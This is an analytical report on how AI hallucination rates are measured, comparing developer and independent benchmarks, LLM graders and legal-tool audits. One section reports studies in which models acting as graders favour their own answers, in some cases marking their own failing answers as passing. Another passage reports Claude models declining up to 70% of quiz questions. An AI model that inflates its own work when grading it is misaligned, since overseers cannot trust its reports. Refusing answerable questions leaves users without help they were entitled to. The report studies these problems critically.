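Graders can agree with physicians about equally well but give the same model very different scores. *MeditronFO* tested Gemma 4 31B on the same physician data and measured a macro-F1 of 0.698, close to GPT-4.1's. But when Gemma graded answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the hardest part of HealthBench, it gave them 34.4%. OpenAI had reported 22.8% for the same model at the same reasoning effort, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The answers came from separate runs, but that probably explains little of the gap. A third grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B,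 gave 50.2% to the same answers Gemma had graded.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and tested nine grader setups against 997 judgments by physicians. The graders' F1 scores ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. Before discussing their differences, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the items they both judged (kappa 0.51, F1 0.756).

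All nine grader setups therefore scored higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, but this doesn't show that they are better judges than physicians. Hisada and colleagues scored the graders against final verdicts that a group including physicians settled after reviewing the disagreements. They scored each physician against one colleague, so one physician's mistakes lowered both physicians' scores.

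Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in the original criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. In another case, an answer could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. Even a grader that applied these criteria exactly would produce the wrong score.

### Errors from retrieved web pages

Web access lets a grader check facts its model hasn't learned, but its verdict then depends on what the search returns. Many graders count a claim as an error if they find no support for it, even if the claim is true but obscure. Amatya and colleagues checked biographical claims against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia as the source, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims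 that web search had supported.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of finding, reading and judging evidence in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators labeled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from a fixed set of web pages. The researchers then gave six models different amounts of evidence and scored their verdicts by macro-F1 over the three labels.

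| Evidence given | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 |

Evidence made both models much more accurate, but they were often wrong even when given the deciding passage. Their accuracy fell when they had to find that passage in a longer text, but hardly fell further when they had to choose among pages. Four smaller models had more trouble choosing among pages. All these results probably overstate how accurate a grader would be if it did its own searching, because the researchers had removed unreliable sites and made sure any deciding passage was among the extracts.

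With the long extract, GPT-5.1 judged about 74% of claims correctly and Sonnet 5 about 75%. Their accuracy fell to 71% and 67% on claims that directly answered the question, although the difference was statistically significant only for Sonnet 5. Users are most likely to act on these direct answers, but they made up only about a quarter of the claims, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects side remarks.

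The answer surrounding a claim can also affect a grader's verdict. When Niwa and colleagues gave graders the question and the full answer along with the deciding passage, the share of claims that the small model LLM-jp-4 judged supported rose from 54% to 93%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's barely changed. OpenAI gave its o3 grader the full answer in the August 2025 test on public prompts. The full answer helps a grader work out whom "she" refers to, but it may also make the grader more likely to accept a confidently stated falsehood.

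### Graders that favor their own answers

Developers often use their own models as graders, so a model's bias toward its own answers could distort the results. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's scores with separate, more trustworthy judgments of quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Revealing the models' names made this bias slightly smaller, so hiding names does not remove it.

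Clear criteria leave models less room to favor their own answers when grading, but don't remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of graders. Criteria about accuracy were less affected than those about communication or emergency referrals.

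Using several graders from different companies reduced graders' bias toward their own outputs but did not eliminate it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders also gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not.

How this bias affects a developer's figures depends on which models are compared. If OpenAI's grader favors OpenAI's models, a comparison with Claude will make OpenAI look better than it should, but a comparison between two OpenAI models may be nearly fair. In the 2025 test on public prompts, o3 graded both its own answers and those of the newer gpt-5-thinking, so any preference for its own answers would have made the reported improvement too small. These studies mostly concern rankings and rubrics, though. Checking a date against a web page leaves less room for preference, and the greater risk there may be that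 the grader has learned the same false information as the tested model.

### When people disagree about what counts as an error

People who check facts often make mistakes. In *CANDY* (2025), people with different levels of education fact-checked 140 Chinese-language questions. Those using web search were right 69% to 86% of the time, depending on their education and the set of questions. With help from GPT-4o as well, the range was 77% to 88%. When an automated grader disagrees with a human checker like these, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

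Some disagreements arise because the evidence is incomplete. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Better-written test cases could reduce some of the disagreement, though ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

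Researchers also differ in how they label claims that the evidence doesn't settle. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of labeled claims, originally had a "neutral" label. It caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the researchers dropped it and had every claim labeled correct or incorrect. Amatya and colleagues counted unsettled claims as unsupported, while Niwa and colleagues gave them their own label. Of the 1,738 claims in Niwa and colleagues' experiment, 250 were refuted and 559 were unsettled, so the error rate is 14% if the unsettled claims count as correct, 21% if a tester leaves them out, and 47% if they count as errors.

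A small difference in how hallucinations are defined can halve the measured rate. Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, tested COACH, a system that uses a trusted Dutch cancer website to give lifestyle advice to people living with the effects of the disease. Two of its developers checked 31 statements of general advice and marked 22% as hallucinations because they weren't strictly traceable to the website. For instance, if the site recommended protein-rich food and COACH suggested nuts and yogurt, they counted that as a hallucination. When they stopped counting such examples, the rate fell to 11%.

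They found no wrong or harmful advice among the hallucinations, so the rate could have been close to zero under the definition of a factual error used for OpenAI's figures. Even the 22% is imprecise because it comes from only 31 statements, which gives a plausible range of about 11% to 40%.

The two developers' overall agreement (kappa) was 0.58, which Ng and colleagues describe as moderate. This figure covers both claims about users' diaries and general advice. Their agreement was much weaker on possible errors than on statements that looked fine. For the general advice, it was 89% on statements judged traceable to the website and 44% on those judged not to be. The published rates come from the consensus they reached after discussing their differences.

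## Independent benchmarks and how they compare with developers' figures

Outside testers also use sets of short questions to compare models from many developers. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience is especially useful for comparing independent and developer figures because Anthropic also runs it for its system cards, and because its results for OpenAI's models sometimes suggest the opposite of OpenAI's own results.

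### How AA-Omniscience works

The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One legal question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in Loveless v. Diehl, a 1963 Arkansas case (Faulkner County). A medical question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men. A professional would normally look up such facts, so the test measures whether a model can recall them and whether it acknowledges when it can't, but is little guide to the quality of its legal or medical advice.

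OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people reviewed them:

1. GPT-5 receives text from an authoritative source, such as official software documentation, and writes a question with one short answer.
2. It rewrites ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.
3. It drops questions that it can't repair or that only test knowledge of the source, such as the date on which someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation.
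4. Artificial Analysis tries the questions on models from many developers and uses the results to keep the set difficult.

The tested model has no web access. It is told to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, so a model that guesses is ignoring an instruction.

An automated grader marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions are strict in places. If a program first supported a feature in version 1.5.0, the answer "1.5" is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the answer is marked "not attempted", although Ginet is right. The instructions are also inconsistent, because they require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts 1.75 meters for a man who is 1.73 meters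 tall.

Artificial Analysis first used a Google model as the grader because its grades matched human graders' more closely than those of three alternatives, including GPT-5. In August 2026 it switched to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for this and two other tests. Luna now grades its own developer's models, but this is less worrying because it checks answers against a key instead of judging the facts itself. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the update changed most models' scores on its overall index by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for a Meta model.

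### From a hallucination rate to wrong answers

Artificial Analysis reports the same net score as Anthropic, multiplied by 100. Its Omniscience hallucination rate leaves out correct answers but includes partially correct ones in the denominator:

Omniscience hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate can be far higher than the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly (79 − 67). It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its Omniscience hallucination rate is about 57% (12 ÷ 21).

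Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates on the page, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original ranking.

The table converts some earlier results. The figures for the first three models come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch article, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The figures for the last three come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* and from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, which both report Artificial Analysis's measurements. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

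| Model | Correct | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | 50% | about 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 37% | 20 |

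From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the Omniscience hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, while wrong answers fell from about 49 per hundred questions to 37. The Decoder wrote that, judged by hallucination rate, the newer model looked like a step backward. Wrong answers fell because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer for it to guess at. It still gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4.7, but it was the most accurate model at the time, so someone who could easily check each answer might have preferred it.

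Artificial Analysis runs the test once per model. Jackson and colleagues repeated it ten times for a few models and found a standard deviation below 0.005. This figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.005 equals half a point on the 100-point scale, because a single question out of 6,000 moves the 100-point net score by more than 0.005.

That covers only variation between runs. A different set of questions would also have produced somewhat different scores. With 3,000 questions, the choice of questions adds a 95% margin of about 2.4 points to Fable 5.2's net score, which is more than the two-point gap between its highest and second-highest effort settings. Comparing the settings question by question would narrow the margin.

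### What version 1.1 changed

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as before, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that no longer separated the models, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

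The new version also has a public portion. Across 86 models at launch, net scores on the public questions averaged only 0.2 points below those on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that the public questions are representative, but weaker evidence that developers haven't trained on them, because the questions were new. For the original version, Artificial Analysis had also chosen the public questions so that models' results would match those on the full set. A gap that opened over the following year would be a better indication of whether developers had trained on the public questions.

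The small size of the older public set helps explain why Claude Mythos 5 had a net score of 0.53 in one of Anthropic's system cards and above 0.57 in another. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 0.065, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.04 or 0.05.

### OpenAI's trend and the outside trend

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the Omniscience hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. With the earlier figures, there are now three changes between models to compare with OpenAI's internal results.

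| Step | OpenAI's own tests | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Steady improvement from GPT-5.2 onward, according to an employee | 81% to 86% | About 49% to 37% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's | 86% to 92% | Lower if Sol got more than about 60% right |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | "Substantially fewer" errors | 92% to 51% | Roughly halved |

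The last column follows from the formula. Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's, and for any accuracy between 40% and 70%, a fall in the rate from 92% to 51% means wrong answers fell by about half. Astra can't have achieved this just by declining to answer more often, because it also got more questions right. The outside test supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement from Sol to Astra.

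On the first two steps, the Omniscience hallucination rate rose while OpenAI's figures fell. The increases are only five or six points, and part of them may be an artifact because Artificial Analysis changed graders along the way. But even an unchanged rate would be far from a 60% reduction.

In *GPT-5.5*, a Hacker News discussion of the release, one reader complained about the April result of 86% and pointed out that Claude Opus had 36%. An OpenAI employee who replied publicly to criticism of the result conceded that Anthropic had done better on this test, but argued that it does not reflect how people use the product. OpenAI trains its models to search the web, the employee wrote, and the test switches search off. The test also gives no credit for a tentative answer and counts a request for clarification as an abstention. The employee added that results on OpenAI's own set of prompts that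 had previously caused errors had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and again to GPT-5.5.

Most of this is correct. The grading instructions do count a request for more context as "not attempted". The complaint about tentative answers is only partly right, since a model that says it doesn't know and then names a candidate avoids the penalty. But the instruction to give "JUST the answer" leaves little room for "I think it's Ginet, though I'm not sure". The employee gave no numbers for the internal results, and OpenAI left factual errors out of the baseline safety tests in GPT-5.4's system card, so nobody outside the company could check the middle step.

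OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version when it tested the model on ChatGPT prompts with browsing on. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of AA-Omniscience questions, which it answered from memory. Search probably accounts for much of the difference, because it lets a model look up details, such as the county of the farm in Loveless v. Diehl, instead of guessing.

The two kinds of test also differ in who chooses the facts. In an ordinary reply, the model selects which facts to include and can keep to those it is likely to get right. Each quiz question requires one particular fact, and Artificial Analysis selects facts that models tend to get wrong. A model could therefore become much more reliable in conversation without becoming any better at detecting when it is likely to be wrong about obscure subjects.

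The models being compared aren't quite the same, either. OpenAI's 60% reduction is relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT, while the 86% is for GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. The Sol that OpenAI tested in August was a ChatGPT version updated since the July release. Artificial Analysis ran Sol at maximum effort, which few ChatGPT users choose.

So OpenAI's figures and the outside ones can both be right. OpenAI's trend is more relevant to a lawyer who uses ChatGPT with search on, despite the gaps in how OpenAI reports it. A company that runs the model without search on specialized questions would learn more from the 86% and 92% figures.

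The overall rankings that developers quote give little weight to accuracy or to avoiding wrong answers. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, cited the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience. The current version of the index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. A model can therefore rank near the top while guessing nearly every time it lacks the answer. In September, under the same weights, Astra beat Sol by 6 points on the whole index, and about 2.5 of those points came from the improvement on AA-Omniscience.

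### The same benchmark with different scores

Having an outsider run the same model on the same benchmark is a sharper check on a developer's honesty. In the first two rows below, the developer's score differs from an outsider's. The last row shows how much a single outside tester's scores can differ.

| Benchmark and model | One score | Another score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified, two Claude models | Anthropic's, about 3 points higher | The benchmark's own leaderboard | Anthropic left out crashed runs, which the leaderboard counted as failures |
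| Hardest part of HealthBench, gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's, 22.8% | *MeditronFO*'s, 34.4% | The grader, in separate runs |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 56%, from the same outside tester | Mainly the software through which the model worked |

Only the HealthBench row concerns the content of answers to ordinary questions, and the developer reported a worse score there than the outside tester did. Both Terminal-Bench scores come from Artificial Analysis, which ran Astra through a simple open-source program for one index and through OpenAI's Codex for another. Because one tester got scores three points apart for the same model, a three-point gap between a developer and an outside tester is not evidence of cheating. A 10-point gap needs explaining, but the grader may be the cause, as it probably was for gpt-oss-120b.

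Artificial Analysis now runs HealthBench and HealthBench Professional itself, with OpenAI models as graders. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade its own results on the Professional version, so those scores will probably differ from outside ones even if both parties carefully test the same model. A similar problem affects GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis uses Surge's tasks but prepares the documents differently and uses a different judge, and it warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

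### When OpenAI tested Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic focused on behavior such as sycophancy and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI included two tests of factual errors, SimpleQA and a set of questions about people, and the models could not browse the web in either test.

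OpenAI reported in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the test questions. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and gave more wrong answers. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models recognized their uncertainty, but added that refusing so often made the models less useful and that their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

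This finding is more credible than a company's test of a rival's models would normally be, because OpenAI had no commercial reason to publish a result in which its competitor's models stated fewer falsehoods. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern three months later with different questions and newer models, and Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates.

### Conversations, summaries and legal documents

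A closed-book quiz can't show whether search solves the problem of factual errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming. The model has to cite a source for each factual statement. An automated judge searches for the source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the statement.

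The lowest hallucination rate in the original results was about 30%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Newer models may well do better. The rate also counts true statements that the cited source doesn't support, so it will tend to exceed the rate of factual errors. Even so, models with search misreported what their sources contained in these conversations, which counts against the argument that search makes closed-book results irrelevant.

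Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from a customer's documents, runs a narrower test in which models summarize articles using only the text supplied. Vectara then uses its own detection model to find statements that the article doesn't support. In November 2025 it moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some very long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. On this set, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had hallucination rates above 10%, while Google's much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3%.

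That order is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from a general ranking. Larger models may add more outside information or interpretation to a summary, which a test of faithfulness penalizes. The result is useful to a bank that wants summaries of its own contracts, but it isn't evidence that Flash-Lite answers general factual questions more accurately than GPT-5.

Artificial Analysis has tried to measure both quality and accuracy with a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA. It has 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey in 24 practice areas, and three automated judges grade each piece of work. Work with a material hallucination, meaning one that matters to the task, gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. A thorough answer therefore can't make up for a dangerous mistake, as it could under an ordinary rubric, but a zero no longer shows whether the work contained a hallucination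 or was merely incomplete.

### Limits of outside benchmarks

GPT-5 wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience, which made it possible to cover 42 topics quickly, but if GPT-5 misreads a source, the question and the answer key can share the mistake. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favor OpenAI's models, though its 81% rate shows that any such advantage was far from decisive. The questions are all in English and draw heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, so a high score in law shows little about how well a model knows Brazilian or Indonesian law.

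Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions in version 1.1 but did not state how many it found. If about 3% of the current questions were faulty, the rate OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, they could account for up to a quarter of Fable 5.2's apparent errors.

Outside testers also make simple mistakes. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis gave the hallucination rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 as 28% in one sentence and 26% in another.

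The independent testers also have commercial interests. DeepLearning.AI, which often reports Artificial Analysis's rankings, disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that its founder, Andrew Ng, has an investment in the testing company. Artificial Analysis built the current version of its legal test with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Vectara sells a remedy for the problem it measures, so it gains when the problem looks serious. These interests don't make the testers' numbers wrong, and readers can at least try AA-Omniscience's public questions themselves.

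A newer difficulty is that Claude Fable 5 and its successors have safeguards that may refuse a prompt or pass it to another model. Artificial Analysis labels its scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 "with fallback" or "default fallback", so some of the answers behind those scores may come from a different model.

The safeguards can improve a model's hallucination rate while lowering its accuracy. Suppose they refused 2% of the questions, all of which Fable 5.2 would have answered correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 79% to 77% and its net score from 67 to 65. But its Omniscience hallucination rate would improve from 57% to 52% (12 ÷ 23), because the grader counts a refusal as "not attempted". If another model answered those questions instead and got half of them wrong, the net score would again be 65, but the hallucination rate would rise to 59% (13 ÷ 22).

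Artificial Analysis says that blocked questions generally have no material effect on its scores. The score with fallback is the right one for ordinary customers because it describes the product they pay for. It is less useful for checking Anthropic's system cards, which give AA-Omniscience results for Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable but with different safeguards. If Anthropic's figure for Mythos differed from an outsider's figure for Fable, the cause could be the safeguards, the fallback model or an error in Anthropic's test, and an outsider with access only to Fable would struggle to tell which.

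## Expert audits of legal research tools

Legal research is a rare field in which outsiders have tested sellers' accuracy claims on the same products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal databases, and in late 2023 both began selling AI tools that answer lawyers' questions in plain English. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

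### What the sellers promised

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Wellen wrote in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate, but that every linked citation would be free of hallucinations. LexisNexis later reworded the post. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), the newer version, calls the citations "verified and reliable" instead.

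Even the original promise was narrower than it might seem at first. One of the checks Wellen lists confirms that the cited cases exist, but a tool's answer can still cite a real case that contradicts it.

Thomson Reuters made a broader claim in *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*. Erik Lindberg, a Westlaw director, described hallucinations there as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and added, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Lindberg also told lawyers to check the sources themselves, and LexisNexis gave its users similar advice. Neither company published an error rate to support its claims about hallucinations.

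### How Stanford tested the tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products on 202 questions. They registered their plan and questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so they couldn't quietly drop questions that the tools answered well. They later reworded a few questions to get more factual answers, but leaving those questions out hardly changed the results.

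| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam problems and questions about legal doctrine |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in Candela Laser v. Cynosure? |

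Forty questions came unchanged from existing collections, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They wanted a hard test, but they chose the questions without knowing which ones the tools would fail. This avoids the bias of building a question set from one model's known errors.

The researchers sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether their citations supported them. For the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same-sex marriage?", the categories work like this:

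- "Yes", citing Obergefell v. Hodges, is accurate.
- "Yes", with no citation, is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.
- "Yes", citing Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination because the source doesn't support the statement.
- "No" is a hallucination because it is false.

This definition is wider than factual error because it includes true statements attributed to the wrong source. It suits legal research, where a lawyer needs both the right answer and an authority to show a judge.

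Three people with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded a random sample of 48 answers using only the written criteria, without seeing the earlier grades, and gave 41 of them the same grade (kappa 0.77).

The results describe the products as they were in spring 2024. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
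|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

With 202 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and 6.5 points for Westlaw's, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it answered without retrieving documents.

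Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. By this rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap between their hallucination rates.

Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's software removed citations to overruled cases after the model had written the answer, which would have made the false statements harder to check.

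### The dispute over the Westlaw tool

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access from Magesh and colleagues. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides but not its full collection of cases and statutes. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), critics objected that the researchers had compared a general research tool from LexisNexis with a much narrower one from Thomson Reuters.

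Thomson Reuters made the same objection in *AI on Trial*, where Emily Colbert, who runs Practical Law, wrote that the company had designed the tool to decline questions outside its guides. This is a good explanation for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not for the 18% that contained hallucinations, since the tool should have declined those questions too.

The two sides also disagree about when the company gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. Colbert wrote that access came in the days before publication, after the researchers offered an advance copy of the study. Magesh and colleagues write that it came after they released their first results. By either account, the researchers had already finished their first round of tests.

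LexisNexis used the study's first version in its marketing. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company told customers that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times its rival's rate. It also repeated its claim that the product's linked citations were hallucination-free, although the study had disputed this.

In late May the researchers put the same questions to AI-Assisted Research. It answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. Thomson Reuters had been right that it was the better tool for these questions, but the tool's high hallucination rate damaged the company's claims more than the first result had.

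Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied on a Thomson Reuters blog that internal tests showed "an accuracy rate of approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". Dahn wrote that the company had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford result was worse partly because the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

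### Can 42% and 90% both be right?

The mix of question types can't explain the gap on its own. Westlaw answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately. Even if it got all 52 false-premise and factual-recall questions wrong, and customers never ask such questions, its accuracy on the other 150 would be only 57%.

Thomson Reuters may also have used a looser definition of accuracy. If it counted every answer without a hallucination, including refusals, as accurate, Westlaw's score on the whole Stanford test would rise to 67%. Combining both assumptions could barely reach 90%, and only if 52 of Westlaw's roughly 67 hallucinations came from the two unusual types of question. The study's breakdown makes that very unlikely, because the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions and hallucination rates remained high on general research.

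Customers' questions may have been easier than Stanford's, even within the same category. Thomson Reuters' graders may also have accepted correct answers with weak citations, or been too lenient in other ways. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or a definition of accuracy, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

A substantial number of hallucinations on a hard test is enough to disprove a claim that a tool avoids them. But such a test can't show how often a typical customer gets a bad answer, and Magesh and colleagues say their rate isn't an estimate of that. A company could make that estimate from a random sample of its customers' questions. Even the 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the sellers' advertising, because if errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer.

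### Vals AI's comparison with lawyers

Dahn also wrote that the industry needed third-party evaluation. Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, published two reports on legal tools in 2025, both using questions from law firms.

Vals AI's February *Vals Legal AI Report* covered seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them, but left legal research for later. Lawyers did the same work without AI, unaware that it was part of a study. On questions about documents, the best tool, from the startup Harvey, scored 94.8%, compared with the lawyers' 70.1%. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7% against the best tool's 65.0%. An automated grader checked each answer against a list of required elements, so a missing clause could lower the score as much as a false statement.

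The October report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, is closer to the Stanford study. Vals tested ChatGPT and research tools from three smaller companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law, one of which it later discarded as faulty. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the three legal tools between 78% and 81%, while the lawyers who answered the questions scored 71%. The legal tools did better on sources, averaging 6 points more than ChatGPT.

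Graders gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were false. Vals suggests that the lawyers lost points because their short answers omitted parts of the reference answer. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI tools, which may matter more to a client than a few missing details.

The questions also specified which jurisdiction's law each tool should search. This removed one of the difficulties Stanford had tested, and the October scores can't show whether legal AI improved after 2024.

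### When sellers can withdraw

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies at the center of the Stanford dispute, were both missing from Vals's October report on legal research. Vals tests products only with the seller's consent and lets sellers withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research right after Vals had written its February report.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part in the October test but did not want its results published. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. vLex told LawSites that the benchmark didn't suit enterprise tools like its own.

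That may have been the real reason, so a withdrawal doesn't prove a bad score. But if sellers are more likely to withdraw when they do badly, the tools' published average will be too high compared with that of the lawyers, who can't withdraw their results. Suppose six tools score 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85, and lawyers score 74. The tools average 72.5, slightly below the lawyers. If the three weakest withdraw, the published average rises to 80, and AI appears to beat the lawyers.

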